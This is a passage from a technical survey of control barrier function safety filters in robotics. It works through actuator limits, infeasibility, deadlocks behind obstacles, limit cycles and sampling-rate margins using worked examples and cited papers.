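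The general rule follows from the edge of the set. There ψ = 0 and v = −α₁p, and the condition reduces to u ≥ α₁|v|, with the second gain gone. Inside the set the term α₂ψ only lowers the requirement. So gain α₁ works at every state of the set up to the speed

u_max/α₁

and on the edge it fails at any higher speed. With α₁ = 2 and u_max = 5 m/s², the top speed is 2.5 m/s. A designer who wants 5 m/s must lower α₁ to 1. (The speed cap needs a constraint of its own, but it causes no conflict, because both constraints only set a minimum for u.)

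A lower gain makes the mass keep a larger distance from the wall. With α₁ = 1, it must be 5 metres away at 5 m/s, which is double its stopping distance. At 0.5 m/s the set requires a distance of half a metre, although the mass could stop in 2.5 centimetres.

This mismatch arises because the first class-K function is linear, while stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. Replacing α₁p with k√p changes the set to v ≥ −k√p, and on its edge the condition is u ≥ k²/2 at every speed. Choosing k² = 2u_max recovers the true limit. Choosing k² = u_max keeps the mass at least twice its stopping distance from the wall and needs only half the available braking. The square root causes a problem at the wall, where its slope is infinite, because Xiao and Belta's theorem requires differentiable functions.

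### The same filter from two starting points

A designer who leaves out the speed cap may see nothing wrong in testing. Suppose the nominal controller always accelerates towards the wall at 5 m/s², and the filter uses gains of 2. If the mass starts from rest 10 metres away, the filter begins to intervene after 1.1 seconds. It brakes at up to 4.4 m/s², which is below the actuator limit, and brings the mass gently towards the wall without contact.

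A mass starting from rest 20 metres away is also inside the set. The filter begins to intervene after 1.9 seconds, when the mass is moving at 9.6 m/s. About 0.12 seconds later, when the filter is braking at only 0.7 m/s², the mass can no longer stop in time. The program still has a solution for another 0.16 seconds. When it no longer has one, the mass is 8.0 metres from the wall and needs 8.6 metres to stop. Even if a fallback then brakes fully, the mass hits the wall at 2.4 m/s.

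The missing property is usually called recursive feasibility, which means that if the program has a solution now, it will also have one at every later step. Here the program first becomes infeasible when the collision is already unavoidable, so an emergency routine triggered by infeasibility starts too late to prevent it.

With both gains equal to 1, the same start needs no more than 2.5 m/s² of braking. The mass exceeds 5 m/s on the way, but only far from the edge of the set, where the condition requires less braking. The speed rule guarantees every state below the cap, but a faster run does not necessarily fail.

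### A theorem that assumes its conclusion

Kim argues that robotics papers often skip this check. He writes out a deliberately empty theorem: if some controller keeps every trajectory that starts in C inside C, then C is forward invariant under that controller. The theorem follows directly from the definition of forward invariance and establishes only that a system is safe if a safe controller exists.

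The main theorem on control barrier functions is meaningful, but it guarantees nothing when an author simply assumes that the chosen h is a control barrier function. Kim counts h as only a candidate until someone proves that it is valid under the true input limits and that the implemented controller is well behaved. For the mass, the assumption "let h be a valid barrier for p ≥ 0" is false, so any conclusion that depends on it is unsupported, even if the derivation is careful.

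He also separates the factors that determine whether the inequality has a solution. The machine fixes the dynamics and the input limits, while the designer can change the function h, the class-K function and the domain on which to claim safety. For the mass, examples of these three changes are adding the stopping distance to h, lowering α₁, and capping the speed.

Zinage and Bakolas (2025), in *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, observe that some designs put a slack variable on the barrier condition as well as on the stability goal. The program then always has a solution, but that solution may violate the barrier condition, so safety is no longer guaranteed. The cruise-control program had slack only on the speed goal.

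Zinage and Bakolas explicitly assume that the system has a stabilizing and safe controller. This is a legitimate premise, since the converse theorem in the first section also starts from a safe controller and derives a barrier. But a user still has to prove that the premise holds for the actual machine, and it is false for a mass with bounded acceleration and the set p ≥ 0.

### Machines that are safe at zero input

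The gap does not appear in some models. Kim calls a system passively safe with respect to a set if the set is forward invariant when the input is zero. If the actuators can deliver zero input, doing nothing keeps such a system safe and no barrier is necessary. The single integrator is the simplest example, since it stays where it is when u = 0. A robot arm is another example if its model takes joint velocities as commands and leaves the tracking to a fast inner controller.

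These models leave out actuator limits, which are the hard part of the problem. Chen and colleagues (2021) write that commanding velocity directly is much like assuming unlimited actuators, because changing a velocity instantly takes infinite force. They accept that the simplification can work at low speeds, where velocity changes are mild, but not for highly dynamic machines. The simplification also assumes stationary surroundings. If an obstacle moves, h changes even while the robot does nothing, and safety depends on a bound on the obstacle's speed and on whether the robot can outrun it.

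Kim reduces many flawed safety arguments to four steps:

1. State the theory for the general model dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.
2. Propose a geometric candidate, such as the squared distance to an obstacle minus a squared radius.
3. Put the candidate into a quadratic program.
4. Conclude that the system is safe.

The experiments model the robot as a single integrator or a velocity-controlled arm. The theory covers machines with inertia, but the experiments cover only those that are safe at rest, so success in them is very weak evidence for the general claim. Kim does not report how often this happens, and limiting the claim to slow, velocity-controlled robots is not an error.

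### Three robots and two kinds of constraint

To show how little such experiments reveal, Kim ran the same test on a single integrator, a three-joint arm and a double integrator. He ran 100 trials for each setting, with a time step of 0.01 seconds. In each trial he varied the start and the goal and placed ten round obstacles, each 0.4 metres in radius, at random in a 10 by 10 metre workspace. He treated the robot as a disc of radius 0.25 metres in the collision check.

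He compared two constraints in otherwise identical quadratic programs. One was the barrier condition, in its second-order form for the double integrator. The other was a naive geometric rule requiring the predicted position to be clear of the obstacles, one step ahead for the first two robots and two steps ahead for the double integrator.

For the single integrator and the arm, both constraints gave 0% collisions and 0% infeasible programs at every gain from 1 to 5. These results alone do not distinguish a barrier function from a rule that looks a hundredth of a second ahead.

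With the double integrator and its acceleration limit of 5 m/s², the naive rule led to collisions in 87% to 93% of trials, depending on the top speed. This is because the rule checks only two steps, or 0.02 seconds, ahead. In that time, a robot at 1 m/s travels 2 centimetres but needs 10 centimetres to stop. At 5 m/s, it travels 10 centimetres but needs 2.5 metres.

The barrier condition did much better at low gains. With both gains at 1 or both at 2, Kim saw no collisions and no infeasible programs at any top speed from 1 to 5 m/s. The table gives his percentage collision rates for the double integrator at higher gains, with the percentage of infeasible programs in parentheses. The two gains are equal in each column.

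| Top speed | Gains of 3 | Gains of 4 | Gains of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0 (0) | 17 (0) | 50 (1) |
| 2 m/s | 31 (0) | 68 (1) | 80 (1) |
| 3 m/s | 33 (4) | 68 (4) | 82 (2) |
| 4 m/s | 32 (6) | 63 (5) | 77 (2) |
| 5 m/s | 30 (5) | 60 (8) | 74 (7) |

The speed rule for the wall does not explain these numbers. It would forbid a gain of 2 at 5 m/s, where Kim saw no collisions, and permit a gain of 5 at 1 m/s, where half the trials ended in a collision. Kim's robot moves in a plane among ten discs, can steer around them, and uses a barrier designed for discs, not a flat wall. The two calculations agree only that higher gains require more of the actuators.

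The infeasibility rates are harder to interpret. Kim reports 0% for the naive rule too, although a constraint that covers only the next 0.02 seconds should leave no admissible command just before contact. The figures in parentheses probably omit some of the moments when no command would have worked.

The zeros at gains of 1 and 2 are easy to over-read. If the true collision rate were 3%, a run of 100 trials without a collision would still happen about one time in twenty. That statistic also concerns random layouts of the kind Kim tested, while forward invariance is a claim about every start in the set, including the rare bad ones. The mass with gains of 2 passes from 10 metres and crashes from 20. Kim says the same of his own data: a collision shows that a tuning is invalid for the tested conditions, but the absence of collisions does not show that it is valid. He adds that even a million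 successful trials would leave the property unproved, and that demonstrations typically run between ten and a hundred. (His separate crowd-navigation study asks what a barrier-based reward adds in training.)

### Computing the largest safe set

If the actuators cannot keep the state in the allowed set from every starting point, the designer has to find a smaller set inside it where they can. Agrawal and Panagou (2021), in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, call this an inner safe set and illustrate it with an unstable system, dx/dt = x + u, where u lies between −1 and 1 and x must not exceed 2. At x = 2 the state grows at a rate of at least 1 whatever the command. The largest set in which a controller can keep the state is x ≤ 1. From x = 1.01, the state passes the limit after about 4.6 seconds even under the strongest command, so a violation can be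 unavoidable while the state is still far from the limit.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest inner set directly. It assigns each state a value, which is the smallest distance from danger over the whole future under the best admissible commands. The states with non-negative values form the viability kernel. For the mass, with p as the distance from danger, the value equals the earlier stopping-distance barrier. The input limits need no separate check because the calculation considers only admissible commands.

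A numerical solver stores the value on a grid, which becomes too large as state variables are added. With 100 points per variable, the mass needs 10,000 grid points, and a quadrotor model with 16 state variables would need 10³². *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) describes direct application as intractable in most cases for this reason, and Chen and colleagues put the practical maximum at four or five state variables. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a car model with five state variables on a race track and recommends it for low-dimensional models with known equations.

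A smaller problem is that a common filter for using the result online can make the machine chatter. The filter interferes least with the nominal controller, leaving it alone until the state reaches the boundary and then switching to the safest command. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) combines reachability with control barrier functions by building the permitted rate of fall, γ, into the reachability calculation. According to *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022), the resulting program is feasible for the same γ and input limits used in the calculation, but the calculation still grows with dimension.

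### Proofs with polynomials

Sum-of-squares methods avoid the grid. *Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions* (Clark, 2021) reduces checking whether a barrier is valid to checking whether a family of polynomial equations has a solution. The barrier is valid if there is no solution, which a pair of sum-of-squares conditions can prove.

Input limits complicate the proof, and many earlier methods either ignored them or searched for a polynomial controller along with the barrier. *Convex synthesis and verification of control-Lyapunov and barrier functions with input constraints* (2022) avoids searching for a controller. For polynomial dynamics and linear input limits, such as a maximum torque on each motor, it verifies a given barrier by solving a single convex optimization problem, which computers can do reliably. Finding a barrier still requires solving a sequence of these problems.

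The methods still have two drawbacks. The computation is polynomial-time in theory, but *Verification and Synthesis of Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that it becomes intractable in practice as the problem grows. Chen and colleagues put the limit at around eight to ten state variables. The second drawback is that a polynomial may fit the true set badly. For the mass, p − v²/(2u_max) with no case distinction is a polynomial and a valid barrier, but it excludes a mass 1 metre from the wall and moving away at 5 m/s, even though that mass is in no danger. In Chen and colleagues' lane-keeping test, reachability gave the largest safe set and the fourth-degree polynomial the smallest.

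### Shrinking the set by hand

Agrawal and Panagou extend the second-order construction so that it takes account of the limits. Start with b₀ = h. At each step, define the next function as the value of db/dt + α(b) under the worst admissible command:

b₁ = min over u in U of (db₀/dt + α₀(b₀))

and so on up to b_N. Each step removes states from which a bad command could cross the previous boundary. At the end the designer must find a class-K function for which some admissible command satisfies the barrier condition for b_N at every state where all the functions are non-negative. If that works, the intersection of the sets is forward invariant under the limits. When the input doesn't appear in db/dt, the minimum changes nothing and the step is the same as in Xiao and Belta's method.

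For the mass with gains of 2, the first step again gives b₁ = v + 2p, and the second gives b₂ = 4v + 4p − 5. The last condition now holds up to 5 m/s, compared with 2.5 m/s for the second-order barrier with the same gains. However, the mass must stay farther from the wall. It must be at least 6.25 metres away at 5 m/s, although 2.5 metres would be enough, and at least 1.25 metres away at rest. Above 5 m/s, the construction fails again with these straight-line functions.

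Online, the method takes about as much computation as an ordinary barrier filter, because the program uses only b_N and its derivatives. The design takes more work. The engineer must choose the number of steps and every class-K function, and Agrawal and Panagou call their own choice for a cruise-control example arbitrary. The engineer must then check the last condition over the whole intersection, and the expressions grow so long that Agrawal and Panagou used symbolic algebra software for one example and automatic differentiation for another. The method also doesn't guarantee a large inner set. *Pareto Control Barrier Function for Inner Safe Set Maximization Under Input Constraints* (2024) treats finding the largest one as a separate goal, and *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) lists combining several barriers with input limits as an open problem.

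### Keeping an escape manoeuvre available

The cruise-control barrier was derived by solving for the smallest margin during a fixed manoeuvre, hard braking. A backup barrier uses simulation to find the smallest margin while the machine runs. The designer supplies a backup controller that respects the actuator limits and a small set of states in which it can certainly keep the system, such as those where the mass is at rest. The safe set is all states from which the backup controller reaches this small set within a fixed time without violating the specification. For the mass, this is the viability kernel if the backup is full braking and the fixed time is long enough.

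Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting program always has a solution inside this set. The filter constrains the margin at each point of the simulated escape. If the machine starts to follow the escape now, the rest of the planned path stays the same, so those margins do not fall and the backup command is always admissible. The proof also requires a class-K function for which the backup controller satisfies the condition in the small set. With this filter, a position constraint no longer poses a relative-degree problem, because under mild conditions the present command affects where the simulated path goes.

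The backup filter moves computation from design to run time. For a car model with three state variables, Chen and colleagues measured about 5 milliseconds per update, compared with half a millisecond or less for barriers computed in advance, which took 37.3 seconds to prepare by reachability and 3.6 seconds by sums of squares. For the 16-variable quadrotor, which neither of those methods could handle, the backup filter took about 33 milliseconds, or roughly 30 updates a second. In practice the program enforces the condition only at sampled points of the simulated path, which introduces an error that must be bounded.

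The safe set also depends on the backup manoeuvre. In the lane-keeping test, a mild backup controller gave a noticeably smaller set than reachability analysis did, and a more aggressive one gave a set almost as large.

The filter can be too cautious even with a good manoeuvre, because it checks only whether the machine could escape now, not whether the nominal plan is itself safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a simulated corridor, where an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly sweeps through at 3 m/s and the robot can reach only 1.5 m/s. The backup controller retreats to a side pocket. Averaged over five trials, the backup barrier left the nominal command unchanged on 28.8% of steps, and the robot kept returning to the pocket and never reached its goal. A filter called gatekeeper, which searches for the longest time the robot can follow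 the nominal plan before it must begin to escape, left the command unchanged on 87.5% of steps, and the robot reached its goal.

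## A robot stopped behind an obstacle: safety without arrival

Unlike the mass that hit the wall, whose barrier was invalid, the robot in this section has a valid barrier. It also has unlimited inputs and a Lipschitz controller. It never leaves the safe set, but it never reaches its goal either. It ends up in what engineers call a deadlock, where the safety correction cancels the command towards the goal and the robot stops short.

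### One disc between the robot and its goal

A robot moves in a plane with dx/dt = u, where the state x = (x₁, x₂) is its position in metres. Its goal is the origin, and a disc of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3) is in the way. The example comes from *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, by Matheus Reis, Pedro Aguiar and Paulo Tabuada. Their barrier is

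h = ½‖x − (0, 3)‖² − ½(1.5)²

The barrier function's gradient is the vector from the disc's centre to the robot. This vector is never zero outside the disc, so some command always satisfies the barrier condition.

The function V = 3x₁² + 0.5x₂² measures the robot's progress. Its graph is a bowl with its lowest point at the goal, the origin, and much steeper sides in the x₁ direction. The simplest nominal controller, k(x) = −∇V = (−6x₁, −x₂), moves the robot straight downhill. With no obstacle, it brings the robot to the goal from anywhere.

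When the robot is at (0, 4.5), the point of the disc farthest from the goal, the nominal command is (0, −4.5), which points straight into the disc. The barrier condition there is 1.5u₂ ≥ 0, and the smallest change to the nominal command that satisfies it gives u = (0, 0). The robot stops and stays there, because the filter's output depends only on the state.

A single bad point would hardly matter if nearby robots slid past it. On the circle, the filter removes the part of the command that points into the disc and keeps the part along the edge, so the robot slides in whichever direction lowers V. If θ is the angle from the top of the disc, then on the circle

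V = 11.25 + 4.5 cos θ − 5.625 cos²θ

On the circle, V is 10.125 at the top, rises on both sides to 12.15 at θ = 66°, then falls to 1.125 at the bottom. The top is a local minimum of V, so every robot on the circle within 66° of it slides to the top and stops. To get around the obstacle from there, the robot would have to let V rise by a fifth, and this controller never allows that.

A robot that starts farther away ends up there too. If it starts at (0, 6) and α(h) = γh with γ = 1 per second, h falls as 3.375e^(−t), and after five seconds the robot is 1.5 centimetres from the disc.

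Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada use a soft-goal program like the one for cruise control, with no separate nominal controller. It minimizes ‖u‖² + pw², where w is the slack on the requirement that V fall at a rate of at least γ(V), a class-K function of V. At (0, 4.5), with γ(V) = V, that requirement is 4.5u₂ ≤ −10.125 + w. Any admissible nonzero u₂ increases the slack needed, and u₁ has no effect on it because the slope of V in that direction is zero. The minimum is therefore at u = 0 and w = 10.125, so the robot stands still.

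The 2020 preprint's theorem on when such a point attracts its neighbours requires the matrix H_V − cH_h to be positive in every direction. H_V and H_h are the matrices of second derivatives of V and h, and c is the number for which ∇V = c∇h at the stopping point, here 4.5/1.5 = 3. The value is 6 − 3 = 3 along the edge of the disc but 1 − 3 = −2 in the radial direction, so the preprint's own example fails the condition as stated. The conclusion still holds because the proof uses only directions along the edge. In the radial direction, the barrier condition itself brings the robot back to the circle.

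The 3 is the distance from the goal to the top of the disc divided by the disc's radius. If the designer replaces the 6 in H_V with another number, the top of the disc attracts robots only when that number exceeds 3. A round bowl, V = ½‖x‖², never produces a trap behind a disc, but it can produce one behind a wide obstacle, such as an ellipse 8 metres wide and 2 metres deep, centred 3 metres from the goal with its long side across the path. A robot that always heads straight for the goal gets stuck at the middle of the ellipse's far side, because every nearby point on the edge is farther from the goal.

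### Where a filter can stop a machine

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give an exact equation for these points. They assume that the nominal controller alone would bring the machine to the goal from every state, that the goal lies strictly inside the safe set, and that at every safe state some command satisfies the barrier condition with room to spare. A state other than the goal is then a stopping point exactly when h(x) = 0 and

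f(x) + g(x)k(x) = δ g(x)g(x)ᵀ∇h(x) for some δ < 0

The left side is the velocity the nominal controller would produce. The right side is a velocity directly opposed to the filter's push. (The paper's equation also has a weighting matrix, for filters that penalize changes in some inputs more than others.) For the point robot, g is the identity, so the equation means that the nominal velocity points straight into the obstacle.

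A machine that the filter has stopped short of its goal must be on the boundary, where h = 0 and no margin is left. At a stopping point dh/dt = 0. The filter must be active there, since otherwise the nominal command would be moving the machine. An active filter holds the barrier condition with equality, so dh/dt = −α(h). Therefore α(h) = 0, which means h = 0.

Checking every point on the disc where the nominal velocity is perpendicular to the edge gives four candidates:

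| Point | Nominal velocity | ∇h | δ | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4.5) | (0, −4.5) | (0, 1.5) | −3 | stops, and nearby robots join it |
| (1.37, 3.6) | (−8.25, −3.6) | (1.37, 0.6) | −6 | stops, but nearby robots on the edge slide away |
| (−1.37, 3.6) | (8.25, −3.6) | (−1.37, 0.6) | −6 | the same |
| (0, 1.5) | (0, −1.5) | (0, −1.5) | +1 | leaves for the goal |

The two points at the sides are saddle points, which draw robots in from some directions and repel them in others.

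The class-K function α does not appear in the equation, and replacing h with another valid barrier for the same set only rescales δ. Mestres and colleagues conclude that the stopping points are the same for every such choice of h and α. Whether a stopping point attracts nearby states does not depend on α, which affects only how fast the state approaches the boundary. Changing α or choosing another h for the same set therefore cannot remove the trap at (0, 4.5).

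Tuning does change which robots get stuck. Suppose the robot starts at (4, 4), well to the side of the disc, where the downhill command is (−24, −4). With γ = 1 per second, the filter immediately changes the command to (−2.2, 1.4). The robot moves upwards, away from the goal, and ends at the top of the disc. With γ = 20, the filter does not change the command until the robot is near (2.3, 3.6). The robot then slides round the lower side and reaches the goal. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada also found in simulation that a robot starting at (4, 4) never reached the origin.

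In the plane, suppose the unsafe region is bounded and in one piece, and every stopping point is either attracting or a saddle. Then the number k of stopping points is odd, and (k + 1)/2 of them are saddles. The disc, for example, has three stopping points, two of them saddles. This is because the paths that run into the saddles divide the surrounding plane into as many regions as there are saddles, and each region contains exactly one attracting point. One of those attracting points is the goal and the others are traps, so there is always one more saddle than there are traps. If the safe set is bounded and in one piece, k is even and half of the stopping points are saddles.

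Stopping points are not always isolated. Mestres and colleagues construct a planar system with one input in which every point on a boundary segment one unit long is a stopping point, and this holds for every linear nominal controller that stabilizes the goal. In another of their examples, attracting traps exist for every stabilizing nominal controller. A more benign case is a linear planar system with one input and an elliptical obstacle, which has exactly one stopping point, a saddle.

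The same equation describes two robots that block each other. Suppose they are swapping places, with goals at (5, 0) and (−5, 0), and must stay at least a metre apart. Each is commanded straight toward its goal, and one filter corrects both commands. If they meet exactly head-on at (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0), each robot's uncorrected command is 5.5 metres per second toward the other, the equation holds with δ = −5.5, and both stop. In terms of their relative position, they are equivalent to one robot and one disc of radius 1, with a round bowl, so the deadlock is a saddle. A small sideways offset doubles about every 0.07 seconds, and they slide past each other. In a corridor too narrow for two, they would have no way past. The filter's output is zero in both deadlocks, so it can't be used to tell whether the task is impossible or the controller has only failed to find a way past.

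### Repairs, and what each one needs

Raising p, the penalty on slack, gives progress more weight in the program, but it does not remove a stopping point like the one behind the disc. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021) prove in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* that if ∇V is a positive multiple of ∇h at such a point and the system's own drift does not raise h there, the point is an equilibrium for every positive p.

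They also show that a program with a soft goal can stop a machine far from any obstacle, which a filter around a good nominal controller never does. In their example, dx/dt = x + u with V = ½‖x‖², and the drift pushes the robot away from the goal. Keeping V low takes effort, which the program trades against slack, so the robot settles at a distance of √(2/p) from the goal. This distance is 0.63 for p = 5 and 0.1 for p = 200, so a higher p helps here. In a second example, where the robot has a position and a velocity, there are no stops in the interior of the safe set for p below about 0.152, but in simulation with p = 0.1 the robot stops on the set's boundary. Above 0.152, two interior stops appear, 2.7 units from the target for p = 1 and 0.86 for p = 10.

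Their remedy starts from a nominal controller that already makes V fall at the required rate, so the program chooses only a correction to it. Like the original program, the new one needs a function V and a valid barrier, but it also needs a mild condition that keeps the controller Lipschitz. It keeps the safe set invariant, leaves the goal as the only stopping point in the interior, and makes every state near the goal converge to it. It also removes stopping points on the boundary where the input has no effect on h. In simulation, both example robots reach the goal exactly from all but one of the starting points shown. In the exception, a robot that starts directly behind a disc of radius 2 centred at (0, 4) still stops at (0, 6).

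No smooth controller of this kind can steer the robot around the disc to the goal from every starting point. Tan and Dimarogonas point to a topological obstruction that Daniel Koditschek and Elon Rimon described in 1990. If every starting point on a loop around the disc led to the goal, the motion would continuously shrink the loop to a single point without crossing the disc, which is impossible. At best, the starting points that don't reach the goal form a thin set, such as the line that leads into a saddle.

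The failure is mild in this way for the disc at (0, 4) with a plain filter around the command −x. A robot one millionth of a radian off the top takes about seven seconds to slide one radian, so it looks stuck and then goes on. Noise in a real machine would shorten the delay. The disc at (0, 3), with its narrow bowl, is worse because a robot pushed away by noise returns to the same spot.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada replace V(x) with V(Qx), where Q is a rotation that the program adjusts as the robot moves. A third constraint keeps ∇V and ∇h from aligning near the obstacle, because the robot can stop on the boundary only where they are aligned. In their simulations, the robot reached the origin from starting points that had previously led to the trap. Their theorem rules out stopping points on the boundary but does not prove that the robot arrives. It assumes that the inputs can push the state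 in every direction, that the obstacle is convex and that V is not radially symmetric. Tan and Dimarogonas note that it also assumes the enlarged program is feasible. If the robot starts on the line directly above the disc, the two gradients are already aligned, which violates the property that the third constraint is meant to preserve.

Reis and Aguiar (2024), in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, seek a weaker guarantee for more systems. They call V compatible with a set of barriers if the goal is the only attracting equilibrium, so saddles may remain. Their method computes a compatible V from an incompatible one and gradually reshapes V while the machine runs. The derivation assumes quadratic V and h, obstacles that do not overlap, and either a linear system or a system without drift whose inputs can move it in every direction. Overlapping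 obstacles must first be merged into one barrier, which may not be quadratic.

Another fix is to perturb the constraints whenever the machine stalls. Reis and Aguiar describe a published method that does this and warn that it can push the machine out of the safe set if the deadlock is on the boundary. By the proof above, every deadlock under a safety filter is on the boundary.

A designer can also avoid the conflict by choosing the safe set to suit the nominal controller. Mestres and colleagues consider h = c − V, where V is a function that the nominal controller always decreases. The nominal controller alone then keeps the robot in the set h ≥ 0, so the filter never acts there, and the robot reaches the goal from every start in the set. The drawback is that the safe set is smaller. For the disc at (0, 3), the set must not touch the disc, which limits V to 1.125 and excludes every position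 more than 1.5 metres below the goal or 0.61 metres to either side.

### Circling and running away

A robot can also fail to reach its goal by repeating a closed path, called a limit cycle, forever. Mestres and colleagues prove that limit cycles do not occur in the plane when α(h) = γh, the number of obstacles is finite and γ is large enough. Every bounded trajectory then ends at the goal or at a stopping point. This does not hold in three dimensions.

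Their counterexample has a ball of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0). Without the filter, the system moves to the goal at the origin: x₁ decays at a rate of 1 per second, while x₂ and x₃ decay at a rate of 6 and rotate round the x₁ axis at 1 radian per second. The filter cancels the motion into the ball. On one circle on the ball's surface, where x₁ = 2.4 and the distance from the axis is 0.917, only the rotation remains. A machine there keeps travelling round the circle, once every 6.3 seconds, for any choice of h and α. The circle is unstable, like a saddle point. A machine on the surface slightly closer to the far pole of the ball, (3, 0, 0), spirals into the pole and stops there. One slightly farther from the pole spirals outwards, gets round the ball and reaches the goal.

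Some safe sets contain states from which every safe trajectory moves away from the goal. Take the mass from the previous section, with position p, velocity v and unlimited acceleration u, and impose the rule v ≥ p − 1. The barrier h = v − p + 1 is valid, because dh/dt = u − v and u can take any value. The target, at rest at p = 0, is inside the set. Yet a mass that starts in the set at p = 2 must obey dp/dt ≥ p − 1, so p is at least 1 + e^t, which is more than 149 after five seconds. This holds for every controller that obeys the rule, so changing the nominal controller or the filter would not help.

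The general condition concerns a linear system dx/dt = Ax + Bu and a safe set aᵀx ≥ b. Suppose there is a non-zero vector c with

cᵀB = 0 and cᵀA = ζ₁cᵀ + ζ₂aᵀ

where ζ₁ > 0 and ζ₂ ≥ 0. The first equation says that no input directly affects the combination cᵀx. The second says that cᵀx grows with its own size, and that staying in the safe set adds to the growth. Every trajectory that starts in the safe set with ζ₁cᵀx + ζ₂b > 0 then runs off to infinity. For the mass, c = (1, 0), a = (−1, 1), b = −1 and both constants are 1. Mestres and colleagues show that every linear system with fewer inputs than states has some safe set of this kind. An obstacle of finite size is less dangerous. If the boundary of the safe set is bounded and γ is large enough for the chosen region of starting states, the trajectories from that region stay bounded.

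### Safe until the solution ends

The mass runs away for ever. A state can also run away in a finite time, and then the guarantee ends with it. Let

dx₁/dt = u, dx₂/dt = x₂²

with h = x₁ as the barrier. The first equation is the point on a line from the first section, so h is valid. The second equation has no input. If x₂ starts at 1, its solution is x₂ = 1/(1 − t), which is 10 after 0.9 seconds, 100 after 0.99 seconds and infinite at 1 second.

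The set x₁ ≥ 0 is still forward invariant, because that property concerns only the time before t = 1. In the first section's example of a finite-time escape, the controller drove the state to infinity, so a better controller would have prevented it. Here the solution ends after one second even if the controller is faultless and holds x₁ at 4.

A real quantity does not become infinite. If x₂ is a temperature in a runaway reaction, part of the machine would melt first, and the equations would then no longer describe it. The value of h does not reveal the rise in x₂, because h does not depend on x₂. Adding a limit such as x₂ ≤ 10 to the safe set does not help, because no input can enforce it. x₂ stays below the limit only if it starts at or below zero. On the set where x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0, x₂ rises towards zero without crossing it, and the solution exists for all time if the controller keeps x₁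 bounded.

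## A digital controller: a continuous-time condition enforced at intervals

The theorem requires the command to satisfy the barrier condition at every instant, but a computer can enforce the condition only at intervals. It reads the sensors, solves the quadratic program and sends a command, which the actuators hold until the next one arrives (a zero-order hold). Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that the filter keeps its guarantee only if the computer solves the program infinitely fast.

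### One step that is too long

Take the point on a line again, with dx/dt = u, a wall at zero and h = x. Let the controller command the fastest approach that the barrier condition allows, u = −γx, and hold each command for Δt seconds. The velocity is constant during that time, so the next sampled position is

x − γxΔt = (1 − γΔt)x

With γ = 20 per second and Δt = 0.1 s, the factor is −1. A point at 1 metre receives the command −20 m/s, reaches the wall after 0.05 seconds and is a metre behind it when the next command arrives. That command is +20 m/s, which takes the point back to 1 metre, and the cycle repeats. With Δt = 0.01 s, the factor is 0.8, so the point moves from 1 metre to 0.8, then to 0.64, and never reaches the wall.

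The barrier in this example is valid, the model is exact, the inputs are unlimited and the formula u = −γx is Lipschitz. Each command satisfies the barrier condition when the computer calculates it. But 0.02 seconds later the point is at 0.6 metres, where the condition allows an approach speed of at most 12 m/s, and it is still moving at 20 m/s.

The point stays on the right side of the wall only if γΔt is at most 1. Between 1 and 2, it crosses the wall back and forth in shrinking swings, and above 2 the swings grow. Sampling therefore limits γ to 1/Δt or less, whereas the continuous-time theorem allows any value. The size of the violation also depends on the nominal controller. If the filter corrects a nominal command of −3 m/s, the point never gets more than 15 centimetres behind the wall, even with γ = 20 and Δt = 0.1 s.

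Delay lowers the cap further. If the computer needs a whole period to finish its calculation, each command acts one sample late, and the next position is the present one minus γΔt times the previous one. A point that starts at rest then stays clear of the wall only when γΔt is at most 1/4. At 100 updates a second, γ = 20 still works, but with γ = 30 a point that starts 1 metre from the wall is behind it at the seventh sample.

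If the delay is known, the computer can compensate for it. It uses the commands it has already sent to predict where the machine will be when the new command takes effect, and applies the condition there. The 2020 paper *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* extends barrier functions to known delays by treating the system as sampled.

### A margin computed from bounds on the dynamics

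One remedy keeps the quadratic program and tightens the condition at each sample by enough to cover whatever can happen before the next one. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, compare several such margins. Their best one has a short proof. Let η ≥ 0 bound how fast dh/dt can fall while the actuators hold a command, and choose a constant c between 0 and 1. At each sample the command must satisfy

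dh/dt ≥ −(c/Δt)h + ½ηΔt

(Breeden and colleagues define the safe set by h ≤ 0, so their inequalities have the opposite signs.) After τ seconds, the falling slope has cost at most ½ητ², and therefore

h(τ) ≥ (1 − cτ/Δt)h + ½ητ(Δt − τ)

Neither term is negative for any τ from 0 to Δt. The state is therefore safe between samples as well as at them.

In the cruise-control example, h = D − 1.8v_f. While the follower holds its wheel force, dh/dt changes at a rate equal to the lead car's acceleration minus the follower's. With both cars limited to 2.45 m/s² and drag ignored, η is 4.9. At ten updates a second and c = 1, the condition becomes stricter by 0.245 m/s, and the car may have to leave 2.5 centimetres more than the headway rule requires. At a hundred updates a second, that margin shrinks to a quarter of a millimetre.

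Cruder bounds can require much larger margins. An earlier margin, from *Control Barrier Functions for Mechanical Systems* (2019), multiplies a bound on how far the state can move in one step by Lipschitz constants for the terms of the barrier condition, and it grows exponentially with the length of the step. Breeden and colleagues computed it for a simulated vehicle that drives forwards and steers to avoid an obstacle of radius 10. At Δt = 0.1 s the margin was 1.3 × 10⁵⁰, too large for any command to satisfy the condition. Replacing the exponential with a linear bound reduced it to 570. Searching the states that the vehicle can reach in one step for the worst change in the condition gave 0.69, and the bound on the second derivative gave 0.13.

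The table shows how wide a strip inside the boundary each condition can close to the vehicle, with the most favourable class-K function.

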